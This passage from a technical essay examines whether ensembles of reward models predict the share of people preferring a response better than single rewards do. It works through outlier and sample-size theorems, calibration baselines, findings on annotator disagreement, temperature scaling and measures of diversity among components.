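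Even the best reward disagrees with many people when opinions are divided, so the definition of an outlier is relative. Let Φ_min be the lowest score that any reward can achieve, and let the ensemble have a calibration error of at most ε. For a chosen β of at least 2, a component is an outlier if

Φ > β · Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε

Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight. A developer can also remove them and keep a calibration error of at most

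(√ε + 1/(β − 1))²

To see why, take a perfectly calibrated ensemble and the reward with the lowest disagreement score. This reward disagrees with people at a rate of Φ_min, which is also its average rate of disagreement with the ensemble's components. By Markov's inequality, components with at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight disagree with it at a rate of (β − 1) · Φ_min or more. Every other component disagrees with it less often than that, so adding the reward's own disagreement with people, Φ_min, bounds the component's disagreement with people by β · Φ_min. When calibration is imperfect, the ensemble's predictions are off by at most √ε on average, and allowing for this at each step adds (β + 1)√ε to the bound.

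### The outlier theorem on real data

The theorem's usefulness depends on how large Φ_min is. A reward's disagreement score can be no lower than one minus the mean majority share, which it reaches if it ranks every pair as the majority does, and no higher than the mean majority share, which it reaches if it ranks every pair the opposite way.

The mean majority share in MultiPref is 63%, so every possible reward scores between 0.37 and 0.63. With β = 3, the outlier threshold is at least 1.11, but a probability can't exceed 1, so nothing counts as an outlier. Even β = 2 gives a threshold of 0.74, above the 0.63 scored by a component that opposes the majority on every pair.

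In general, the theorem can exclude something only if β is below M/(1 − M), where M is the mean majority share. The table applies this condition to the four datasets, assuming perfect calibration, which is the most favourable case. The last two columns give the values that the theorem's guarantees approach as β rises to that limit.

| Dataset | Possible disagreement scores | Upper limit on β | Outliers' maximum weight | Error bound after removal |
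|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.37 to 0.63 | 1.70, below the required 2 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 2.85 | 54% | 0.29 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.24 to 0.76 | 3.17 | 46% | 0.21 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.16 to 0.84 | 5.25 | 24% | 0.055 |

On HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, the theorem still allows outliers to hold about half the ensemble's weight. Its upper bound on error after removing outliers is also worse than the error of a model that always predicts 1/2, which is at most 0.12 on HelpSteer2 and 0.13 on PersonalLLM.

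Reddit TL;DR has the largest majorities, so the theorem is most likely to be useful there. Three times the minimum is 0.48, which is below the maximum of 0.84, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble could have outliers to exclude. But a calibration error of 0.01, which 25 components can reach in principle, adds 0.4 and raises the threshold to 0.88, above the maximum. The error would have to be below 0.0081 for β = 3 to exclude anything, and even then outliers could hold half the weight. Small panels also tend to overstate majorities, so the true range of scores is probably narrower than the table shows.

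Removing extreme components can do damage. Halpern and colleagues rank the components by how much they disagree with the ensemble's prediction, remove those that disagree most, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), and rescale the remaining weights. This requires no further votes from annotators, but it removes components up to that weight even if none of them is an outlier.

Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair. One component, with weight 0.75, always matches the majority, and another, with weight 0.25, always matches the minority, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. With β = 5, the rule removes the minority component, even though its disagreement score of 0.75 is far below the threshold of 1.25. The remaining ensemble predicts that everyone agrees on every pair, and its error is 0.0625, the theorem's upper bound.

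A developer could avoid this by estimating each component's disagreement score from held-out votes and removing only the components that score above a threshold chosen in advance. The estimate is unbiased even with one vote per pair, because it is the share of votes that go against the component. The developer could then measure the calibration error again rather than rely on the theorem's bound.

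No threshold on this score would reliably catch a component that is dangerous only in rare cases. If a component behaves normally on 99% of pairs but makes a choice that everyone rejects on the other 1%, those choices raise its score by at most 0.01. A harmless component that often favours shorter answers than most people do could score much higher. Excluding unacceptable behaviour therefore requires a separate test of which answers each component favours, in addition to measuring how often the majority disagrees with it.

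### How the need for data grows

A small ensemble might match the training votes and still fail on new prompts. Halpern and colleagues bound the difference between an ensemble's average squared error on N training pairs and its expected squared error on new ones, with both errors measured against observed votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference for every possible ensemble of k components is at most

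√[2d′ ln(eN/d′) / N] + √[ln(1/δ) / (2N)]

where d′ = 20(d + 1)k · ln[2(d + 1)k]. Here d is the VC dimension of a single component, which is the largest number of pairs on which such components could produce every possible pattern of votes. A larger d means that a component can fit more patterns by chance, including ones that won't hold for new pairs. For a linear reward head on a frozen network, d is at most the number of features.

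The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 4,096 features. With d = 4,096 and k = 8, the complexity term is

d′ = 20 × 4,097 × 8 × ln(2 × 4,097 × 8) ≈ 655,520 × 11.09 ≈ 7.3 million

PersonalLLM, the largest of the four datasets, has 263,256 pairs, about one twenty-eighth of this, and MultiPref has less than one seven-hundredth. With so few pairs, the logarithm in the first term is negative and the formula doesn't give a bound. It would take about 39 million pairs to bring the first term below 1, the largest possible squared error, and about 12 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

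This is the favourable case, since a whole network can generally produce far more patterns than a linear head, and Halpern and colleagues appear to have trained all the parameters. The theorem also assumes independent pairs, but each PersonalLLM prompt supplies 28 pairs built from the same eight responses.

The formula is more useful for showing how data needs grow with k. Its first term depends only on the ratio N/d′, so keeping that term constant requires N to grow in proportion to d′, which grows slightly faster than k. With one component, d′ is about 740,000. Eight components need about ten times as much data as one for the same guarantee, and sixteen need a little over twice as much as eight. Given the 1/(4k) bound, halving the guaranteed calibration error therefore takes twice as many components and slightly more than twice as many pairs.

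These amounts of data are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem covers every ensemble the components could form, including those that fit the training votes by coincidence, but actual training explores only a small fraction of these ensembles. Large neural networks often generalise well from datasets far smaller than bounds of this kind require.

Testing one finished ensemble on new pairs takes much less data because the test has to cover only that ensemble. MultiPref has 532 test prompts. With one pair from each, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured squared error within 0.06 of its expected value with 95% probability, and the actual uncertainty is usually smaller. This holds only if the developer didn't use those pairs to choose the weights or decide when to stop adding components.

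## Do several reward models match human preference frequencies better than one?

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward components on each of their four datasets to find out whether training can produce the small ensembles that the proofs allow. Each component started from a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B and was trained for one pass through the data. For Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset, the starting copy had already been through RLHF. They then measured the calibration error on unseen prompts, using every ensemble size from one to eight components, and compared the results with the single-reward floor.

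Ensembles of two to four components had lower errors than the floor, and using more than about six reduced the errors little further. The caption of the results figure states this for all four datasets, but the main text states it only for "many cases". The paper plots the errors as curves without listing their values and mentions no repeated runs, so small differences between points on a curve are weak evidence.

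This is strong evidence against deterministic rewards, since any of them would be expected to score above the floor on new votes. But Halpern and colleagues asked whether a small ensemble could match vote shares better "than any single reward model", and the floor covers only rewards that, for each pair, predict that everyone will choose the same response. They did not test a model that always predicts 1/2, or a Bradley-Terry reward trained on soft labels and read as a probability.

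### What simpler predictions would score

The published mean majority shares give a rough estimate of how those missing baselines would do. Let m be the majority's share on a pair and M its average over the dataset. The floor is the average of (1 − m)², which is at least (1 − M)² because an average of squares can't be lower than the square of the average. The floor is at most (1 − M)/2 because 1 − m is never more than 1/2. Always predicting 1/2 gives an error equal to the floor plus M − 0.75.

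The last column of the table is for a single reward that ranks the majority's choice higher on every pair, as assumed for the floor, but always gives that choice the same probability, M. Its error is the variance of the majority shares, which is at most (M − 0.5)(1 − M).

| Dataset | Mean majority share | Single-reward floor | Always 1/2 | Always 1/2 minus the floor | Majority's choice at one fixed probability |
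|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.07 | −0.12 | At most 0.05 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.01 | At most 0.06 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.13 | +0.01 | At most 0.06 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.17 | +0.09 | At most 0.05 |

On MultiPref, a constant prediction of 1/2 beats the floor by a wide margin. An ensemble could therefore also beat the floor by a wide margin and still do worse than this constant prediction, which does not depend on the responses.

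It's even possible to get the reported pattern from components that have learned nothing. Suppose k equally weighted components each choose between two responses by tossing a coin. Their average vote is 1/2, with a variance of 1/(4k), so the expected error is

(m − 1/2)² + 1/(4k)

on each pair. On MultiPref this ensemble beats the floor once 1/(4k) is below 0.12, which takes only three components. The second term is 0.25 with one component, 0.063 with four, 0.042 with six and 0.031 with eight, so the curve also flattens at about the point where Halpern and colleagues found that gains tapered off.

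Halpern and colleagues themselves call their components weak, and they report no accuracy for any of them. With batches of up to 512 pairs, one pass through MultiPref's 9,413 pairs could take as few as 19 updates. The MultiPref curve alone can't establish that the components learned much about people's preferences, though this doesn't mean they were guessing at random.

Coin-tossing can't explain the results on the other datasets. An ensemble would need 26 coin-tossing components to beat the floor on HelpSteer2, and no number would be enough on the other two. The Reddit TL;DR result is the most convincing, because an ensemble below the floor on that dataset must also beat the constant prediction of 1/2 by about 0.09. Its components must therefore have learned a good deal about which summaries people prefer.

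A single reward that ranks every majority choice first might still do as well. The average of (1 − m)² equals (1 − M)² plus the variance of m, so giving every majority choice the same probability M lowers the error by exactly (1 − M)². That saving is 0.137 on MultiPref, 0.068 on HelpSteer2, 0.058 on PersonalLLM and 0.026 on Reddit TL;DR. An ensemble would have to beat the floor by more than these amounts to do better than this single reward. Like the floor, the single reward is idealised, since no trained model predicts every majority correctly, but it is a fairer comparison for a probabilistic prediction.

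These calculations use averages over whole datasets, and the averages for the held-out prompts may differ. For PersonalLLM, the published number of pairs matches the number for the training prompts, so the published average may describe only those. On HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, a shift of two percentage points in the mean majority share would reverse the order of the floor and the constant prediction. Reddit TL;DR has 845 test prompts and 729 training prompts, so its average depends heavily on how the two sets compare.

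MultiPref's 63% is also lower than the 69% that coin tosses would produce, perhaps because the total includes ties. At 69%, the constant prediction's advantage would be about 0.06 instead of 0.12, and it would take five coin-tossing components to beat the floor instead of three. The conclusion for MultiPref holds as long as the true average is below 75%.

### The single reward they had already trained

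One of the missing baselines would require no further training. The first component of each ensemble learns from soft labels, so its sigmoid already gives preference probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues count its preferences as whole votes. Scoring those probabilities on the held-out pairs would show how much of the improvement over the floor comes from using one model's probabilities instead of whole votes.

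They also point out that soft labels naturally suit a single Bradley-Terry reward. Their reason for ignoring the size of the gap concerns the policies. In an appendix, they consider an alternative definition of calibration, which uses the probability that each component's policy would write A rather than B. Under that definition, a single reward could exactly match the necklace vote when β = 1.

Halpern and colleagues set this definition aside because it makes the calibration error depend on the starting model and complicates the proofs and the training. That choice is reasonable for studying policies under a weak penalty, but it excludes the strongest single-model competitor when the goal is to find which reward model best predicts the share of people who prefer a response.

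### Why annotators disagree

That competitor's performance would depend partly on what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators chose different responses, leaving out those where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. The pairs they examined made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and one pair could have several causes.

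| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
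| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

The percentages are approximate. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and when three of them labelled 50 more from each, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Still, taste and unclear requests account for most of the disagreement among annotators. Errors account for a sizeable part too, because annotators can miss a mistake or differ over how serious it is. A model that matched the vote shares would also reproduce those votes.

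Several components can easily represent disagreement about detail, the most common cause, because one component can score longer answers higher and another can score shorter ones higher. A single score per response can also come close. If three of four annotators always prefer the longer answer and one always prefers the shorter, the longer answer gets 75% of the votes in every comparison between a short, a medium and a long answer to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry scores can't match this exactly, because the score gap between long and short must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. The best fit predicts about 69% for each neighbouring pair and 84% for long against short, with an average squared error of about 0.005. A deterministic reward has an error of at least 0.0625 on the same votes.

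For the kind of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found most often, a single probabilistic reward could remove more than 90% of a deterministic reward's error even when the pairs form a closed loop, and all of it when each prompt has only one pair. An ensemble is therefore most likely to gain a large advantage by learning better than the single model.

### A single reward trained on every vote

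There is reason to think that a single reward model learns badly here. The table gives fuller results from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training on majority labels with training on all votes. Each figure is the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher. A contested pair is strongly contested if some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

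| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A well-calibrated reward model would assign much higher probabilities to agreed preferences than to contested ones. On MultiPref, the model trained on all votes assigned almost the same probability to both, with a slightly higher one for the pairs that divided people most. It had become less confident overall, but not more so on the contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, the probability was higher for agreed preferences, but by only four percentage points.

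Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' ratings from 1 to 5 instead of their choices. When they used every annotator's ratings, the predicted ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 0.68 for agreed preferences and 0.57 for contested ones. This separation was clearer, but it disappeared for strongly contested pairs, where the average difference was 0.69.

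These averages don't translate directly into calibration errors, because they measure confidence in the model's own choice, even when that choice was wrong. The strongly contested groups are also small, with only 74 and 69 pairs. Even so, on MultiPref the single reward behaves much like the predictor in the last column of the earlier table, which uses one probability for every pair. If that is typical, a single reward beats the floor comfortably but doesn't capture the differences between pairs. An ensemble could justify its extra training compute by capturing them, provided that its components disagree on the same pairs that people do.

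### Adding a variance

Zhang and colleagues instead kept one reward model but had it predict a distribution of values for each response rather than a single number. They trained it on all the votes and tested whether it could distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward modelling.

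That is a substantial improvement in finding contested pairs, but it is little evidence about calibration error, because AUROC depends only on the order of the disagreement scores. A model could rank every contested pair above every agreed one while predicting 51% where the vote was 75%. The ordering is enough for a developer who wants to send divisive prompts to a human reviewer, but not for one who wants the preference frequency.

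Fang and colleagues come closer to measuring the numbers. They trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM and compared four kinds:

- a Bradley-Terry reward trained on majority labels
- a Bradley-Terry reward trained on soft labels
- a Gaussian reward trained on soft labels
- an anchored Gaussian reward, which also learns from the two coarse quality labels on each response

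The coarse labels came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek V4 language models used as a judge. All results below are for rewards built on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

Fang and colleagues report results on two public benchmarks rather than on held-out vote shares. RewardBench contains pairs of responses in which one is meant to be clearly better, while PPE-P is built from people's votes on chatbot answers. Both record a single winner per pair, so the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome, which is 0 or 1.

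On RewardBench, a model scores better by being confident in the right answer and worse by predicting a 75–25 split, even when people really are split that way. When trained on MultiPref, the reward model that learned from majority labels scored better on RewardBench (0.194) than the one that learned from soft labels (0.209). PPE-P has a single vote for each pair, so its sampling noise is large, but the noise doesn't favour any model.

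The next table gives the PPE-P results for rewards trained on two of the datasets, using the anchors from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column is calculated as a(1 − a), the Brier score of a model that picks the winner in a fraction a of the pairs and always gives its choice probability a.

| Training data | Reward model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score at one fixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
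| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 57.1% | 0.295 | 0.245 |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 59.3% | 0.236 | 0.241 |
| MultiPref | Gaussian | 57.7% | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| MultiPref | Anchored Gaussian | 58.2% | 0.239 | 0.243 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 60.3% | 0.285 | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 60.9% | 0.267 | 0.238 |
| HelpSteer3 | Gaussian | 60.3% | 0.264 | 0.239 |
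| HelpSteer3 | Anchored Gaussian | 61.4% | 0.246 | 0.237 |

Always predicting 1/2 would score 0.25. Three of the four rewards trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than that, although they picked the winner about 60% of the time, because their probabilities were much too close to 0 or 1. Replacing the probabilities with one fixed number would have improved all four HelpSteer3 rewards. On MultiPref, the three rewards trained on soft labels did slightly better than one fixed probability would have, so the size of their score gaps carried a little information.

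Soft labels lowered the Bradley-Terry reward's error on both datasets, by 0.059 and 0.018. Adding a variance had no clear effect, raising the error by 0.006 on MultiPref and lowering it by 0.003 on HelpSteer3. Fang and colleagues describe the two models as comparable and note that an earlier thesis by Evan Frick reached the same result. They also found that without anchors, the Gaussian reward's predicted mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little information.

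Anchors weakened that correlation and improved most of the scores. On RewardBench, the anchored reward trained on MultiPref had an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for the soft-label Bradley-Terry reward, and a Brier score of 0.167. But the anchors also add information from outside models that may assess quality far more accurately than a three-billion-parameter reward, and none of the baselines received that information. Training a Bradley-Terry reward on the same coarse labels would help to separate the benefit of a well-defined variance from that of a stronger model's labels. On PPE-P, where people's votes determine the preferred response, the anchored reward had the lower error after training on HelpSteer3 but not after training on MultiPref.

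Fang and colleagues discuss the ensemble method of Halpern and colleagues and adopt the same soft labels, but they don't use an ensemble as a baseline. Halpern and colleagues don't include a single probabilistic reward. The two papers share three datasets, but their results can't be compared because one measures squared error against held-out vote shares and the other measures it against single winners on different prompts.

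### Recalibrating instead of retraining

If much of the error comes from overconfidence, a developer can correct the trained model's probabilities without retraining it, which takes less computation than using a variance or an ensemble. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classification task in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Their main dataset consists of 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. Annotators rated each comment's severity as mild, moderate or severe, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

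Bisharat and colleagues trained a DeBERTa language model on each comment and the five before it in the thread. One version learned from the majority's label and another from the full distribution of labels, with everything else the same. They used ten-fold cross-validation and kept each Instagram post's comments in a single fold, so no model was tested on a thread it had trained on.

Adjusting the majority-trained model's probabilities produced most of the improvement in matching the annotators' distribution, and training on the distributions added only a little more. The same was true on two more datasets, one about abuse and one about irony. Accuracy was little help in choosing between models, because two models that agreed with the majority equally often could differ greatly in how well they matched the full distribution.

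In Kohli's experiment, label smoothing similarly achieved 57% of the improvement in KL divergence that came from real vote shares. In both tasks, much of the gain came from making the model less confident in general.

The same adjustment is easy to apply to a reward model. Temperature scaling would divide the score gap by a constant T, fitted on held-out votes:

q = σ(d / T)

If training on majority labels produces a reward gap of 3 on the necklace pair, the model predicts that 95% of people will prefer A. Dividing the gap by T = 2.73 lowers the prediction to 75%, which matches the vote. This doesn't change the order of the responses, and fitting T takes only a small set of pairs with their votes.

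But every other pair with a gap of 3 would also move to 75%, including pairs on which everyone agreed. Temperature scaling can only use differences already in the scores. Zhang and colleagues' majority-label reward made about equally confident predictions on MultiPref's agreed and contested pairs, so no value of T could make its predictions for the two groups very different. Recalibrating such a reward would remove its general overconfidence, worth up to (1 − M)² against the floor, but would improve little else.

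Classifiers may be easier to correct than rewards in this respect. A severity classifier divides its probability among the levels for a single comment, so a comment between mild and moderate will tend to get a less confident prediction even if the model was never trained on split votes. A reward model scores two responses separately, and two responses that people disagree about can differ greatly in length or style, and therefore in score. How well the classification result applies to reward models depends on how often this happens, and the MultiPref figures suggest that it happens often.

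The choice of comments may also have affected the result. Bisharat and colleagues left out 1,757 comments (15.5% of those annotated as cyberbullying) on which no severity level had the most votes. This was reasonable because the majority-trained model needed a single label, but these comments were among those that split the annotators most evenly. Excluding evenly split pairs from a preference dataset would remove those on which an overconfident reward model makes its largest errors.

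### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test would train all the candidates from the same starting model on the same soft labels and score them against the same held-out votes. It would need more than one single-reward baseline, since each would explain a different part of an ensemble's apparent advantage:

- A constant prediction of 1/2 reveals whether a model has learned anything useful from the responses.
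- A Bradley-Terry reward trained on majority labels, with a fitted temperature, gives the benefit of lower confidence alone.
- A Bradley-Terry reward trained on soft labels, also with a fitted temperature, is the main competitor.
- A Gaussian reward adds a variance without adding a second model.
- Eight soft-label rewards trained with different random seeds, with their probabilities averaged, use as much computation as an ensemble of eight components.

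The averaged copies are important because combining models reduces error even when the models don't represent different viewpoints. Suppose random variation in training puts a single reward model's prediction off by 0.15 on a typical pair, which adds 0.0225 to its squared error. If the eight copies' errors were independent, averaging would cut this to 0.0028. Real copies share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller, but it could easily be as large as the advantage one might otherwise attribute to modelling disagreement.

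Researchers should also train the stagewise ensemble to perform as well as it can, by randomising the order of the responses or using the corrected loss. They should use the same validation prompts, and no test prompts, to choose each method's temperature, weights or number of components.

MultiPref would be large enough to detect a modest difference. If each of four voters is equally likely to prefer either response, the vote share has a standard deviation of 0.25. For two models whose predictions differ by about 0.15 on a typical pair, the difference in squared error then has a standard deviation of about 2 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.075 per pair due to the votes. With one pair from each of the 532 test prompts, the standard error is 0.075/√532, or about 0.003. An advantage of 0.01 in mean squared error would be about three standard errors, although variation between prompts would make the test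 somewhat less precise.

The results should report the overall error and its decomposition into reliability and resolution. Better reliability alone would suggest a general correction of confidence, which temperature scaling could provide. Better resolution would mean that the model could better distinguish the pairs people disagree about from those they agree on. If the stagewise ensemble had better resolution than both the soft-label reward and the averaged copies, that would be good evidence for letting separate components cast whole votes. If the averaged copies matched it, the benefit would come from averaging. If one soft-label reward matched them all, a developer who only wanted to predict preference frequencies would have no reason to train the other seven models.

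Most prompts in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR have too few comparisons to form a closed loop, so this experiment would mainly compare how well the methods learn. To find out whether people's preferences are ever too complicated for one score per response, researchers would need human votes on every pair among at least three responses. The same four annotators could judge all six pairs among four responses to a prompt, so that a change of annotators could not cause a cycle in the preferences. Five hundred prompts would take 12,000 judgments, less than a third of the number in MultiPref.

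## How is diversity among reward components measured?

Eight copies of one reward model would rank every pair the same way, so together they would predict no better than a single deterministic reward. The share of votes for a response can fall between 0 and 1 only if the components differ. How much they should differ depends on how much people differ, but the usual measures of diversity are calculated from the components alone.

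### Three measures on a small ensemble

Suppose three components rank four responses to the same prompt.

| Component | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 0.25 | A, C, B, D |
| 3 | 0.25 | C, D, A, B |

Four responses make six pairs. The disagreement rate D between two components is the share of pairs that they order differently. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

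τ = 1 − 2D

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings have a τ of −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Components 1 and 2 order only one of the six pairs differently, B and C, so D is 1/6 and τ is 0.67. Components 1 and 3 differ on four pairs, which gives a τ of −0.33, and components 2 and 3 differ on three, which gives 0. The average τ across the three comparisons is 0.11.

That average ignores the weights. The effective number of components uses nothing else:

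1 / (α₁² + α₂² + α₃²) = 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) ≈ 2.67

This measure equals the actual number of components when their weights are equal, and it falls towards 1 as a single component takes all the weight. But three identical components with these weights would also score 2.67.

The weighted disagreement rate takes account of both rankings and weights. It is the probability that two components, drawn at random according to their weights, disagree on a random pair. A draw can pick the same component twice, in which case there is no disagreement. Here it is

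2 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 4/6 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 3/6) ≈ 0.27

### A ranking test on 50 prompts

Halpern and colleagues measured τ on each of 50 prompts that they had not used for training, then averaged the results. For each prompt, the starting model wrote 100 responses at a high temperature, which makes sampled text more varied. Every component then ranked all 100 responses, which gives 4,950 pairs per prompt. For the Reddit TL;DR ensemble, the prompts came from that dataset's validation set. For the other three ensembles, they came from PRISM, a separate dataset that covers values and controversial topics.

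The averages and disagreement rates below are calculated from the published τ values for each pair of components. For PersonalLLM, those values cover only seven components.

| Dataset | Average τ | Lowest and highest τ | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.15 | −0.33 and 0.69 | 42% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.20 | −0.06 and 0.43 | 40% |
| PersonalLLM | 0.26 | 0.15 and 0.35 | 37% |
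| Reddit TL;DR | 0.40 | 0.22 and 0.50 | 30% |

The average τ among eight components can't fall below −0.14, because even when they split 4–4 on every pair of responses, only 16 of the 28 pairs of components disagree. MultiPref's average of 0.15 is therefore close to the bottom of the possible range. The τ values behind this average vary widely. Components 5, 7 and 8 partly repeat one another, with τ between 0.60 and 0.69, while component 2 has a negative τ with six of the other seven.

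Halpern and colleagues conclude that the components are distinct, and they treat the test, best-of-N sampling, as a substitute for training a separate policy on each one. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the one with the highest reward is kept. Only the top of the ranking affects that choice, but τ gives a swap between the 60th and 61st responses the same weight as a swap between the first and second.

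Halpern and colleagues also show which response each of the first five components ranked highest on three hand-picked example prompts. On whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses were all cautious and neutral. One was a single plain sentence, one dwelt on spiritual guidance, and another distinguished historically confirmed parts from symbolic ones. On the hardest sport to play, components 1 and 5 had the same top response, and component 3's was a list that included chess. On how long capitalism has until it fails, component 1's top response disputed the premise, while component 3's began by defining terms.

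The chosen responses differ mostly in length, tone and emphasis. None takes a firm side, perhaps because the starting model rarely generated one that did. Even a component that scored strong opinions highly could select only from the 100 responses it was given.

### How much diversity a good fit requires

If the ensemble predicts a share q for response A, two components drawn at random according to their weights disagree with probability

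q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

because either one can be the component that votes for A. In the same way, two random people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In a perfectly calibrated ensemble q equals p on every pair, so its components disagree exactly as often as two random people do. On the necklace pair, with p = 0.75, that is 37.5% of the time. On a unanimous pair they never should.

On Reddit TL;DR, disagreement among components can be roughly compared with disagreement among labelers, because the ranking test used the same kind of prompt as the dataset. Two labelers disagreed 28% of the time in the training data, and two different components disagreed on 30% of pairs. If the eight components had equal weights, two random draws would pick the same component one time in eight, which would lower the disagreement rate to 26%. Halpern and colleagues don't report the weights, and people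 never judged the 100 sampled summaries. Still, the higher τ on Reddit TL;DR is not a sign of too little diversity, because its labelers agreed more and a calibrated ensemble should too.

The right amount of disagreement is not enough for a good fit. Write vⱼ for component j's vote, which is 1 if it prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. The ensemble's squared error on a pair then splits into two parts:

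(q − p)² = Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − p)² − q(1 − q)

The sum is the average error of the individual components, and q(1 − q) is half their disagreement rate. The parts for the necklace pair are as follows:

| Weight voting for A (q) | Disagreement rate | Average component error | Half the disagreement rate | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |
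| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

More diversity does not always improve the fit, even though the formula subtracts it. A component can add disagreement here only by siding with the minority, which raises the average component error. Moving from q = 1 to 0.75 adds 0.125 to that error and 0.1875 to the amount subtracted, so the fit improves. Moving on to 0.5 adds another 0.125 to the error but only 0.0625 to the amount subtracted, which leaves the ensemble as far from the vote as it was at q = 1, with no diversity. At q = 0.25 the components disagree with each other exactly as often as people do, but most of them side with the human minority.

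### A reward and its exact reverse

If any reward model is combined with a copy that reverses the sign of every score, and each has a weight of 0.5, their τ is −1 on every prompt. The effective number of components is 2, and two random draws disagree half the time, which is the maximum. But the ensemble predicts 1/2 for every pair, regardless of what the original model rewards.

This ensemble would pass both of Halpern and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, because always predicting 1/2 beats the single-reward floor there and no pair of components could have a lower τ.

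The stagewise procedure can drift towards a pair of mirror-image components if the training file always lists the majority's choice first. MultiPref's first two components have a τ of −0.07 on the PRISM prompts, so they aren't mirror images there. But the second has a negative τ with five of the six components trained after it. It may represent a minority taste, or it may have learned to oppose majorities in general, with the later components moving the combined vote back towards the majority. Its choices on held-out unanimous pairs would help to settle this, since a component with a real minority taste should still agree with the annotators on those pairs.

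### Different values or only noise?

The components' reward heads are randomly initialised, so before training they rank responses in unrelated ways and τ is about 0 on average. τ rises when the components learn something in common from the votes. A low τ may therefore mean that the components have learned little, rather than that training has made them different.

The length of training can't fully explain how much the components agree. With batches of 512, one pass through Reddit TL;DR's 3,217 pairs takes seven updates, fewer than on any other dataset, yet the components trained on it agree most. They had the advantages of starting from a model that had already been through RLHF and of ranking responses to familiar prompts.

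The other ensembles were tested on data less like their training data. MultiPref's training pairs came from several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and HelpSteer2's came from ten. The test responses all came from one model, on prompts from another dataset. The differences between these responses may have been too small, or too unlike those in training, for the components to rank the responses consistently.

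A simple model gives an idea of how much noise it would take. Suppose all eight components share one taste, each adds its own random error to every score, and both parts follow a bell curve. Then

τ = (2/π) arcsin(s)

where s is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the common taste. An s of 0.23 gives MultiPref's 0.15, and an s of 0.59 gives Reddit TL;DR's 0.40. So noisy readings of a single taste could have produced any of the four averages.

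The missing control could be a set of soft-label rewards that differ only in their random seed, which a fair test of calibration would need anyway. Researchers would have these rewards rank the same 100 responses to the same 50 prompts. If their average τ were also about 0.2, the low values would not be evidence that the stagewise procedure produces different viewpoints. If their average τ reached 0.8, the procedure would be responsible for most of the difference.

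Annotators' votes are needed to check whether the components disagree on the same pairs that people do. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the components of a good ensemble should disagree much more often when annotators split 2–2 than when they were unanimous. Random error also tends to make components disagree when the two responses have similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues found similar score gaps on contested and agreed pairs, so noise alone should cause disagreement about equally often on both.

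### Ensembles meant to cancel errors

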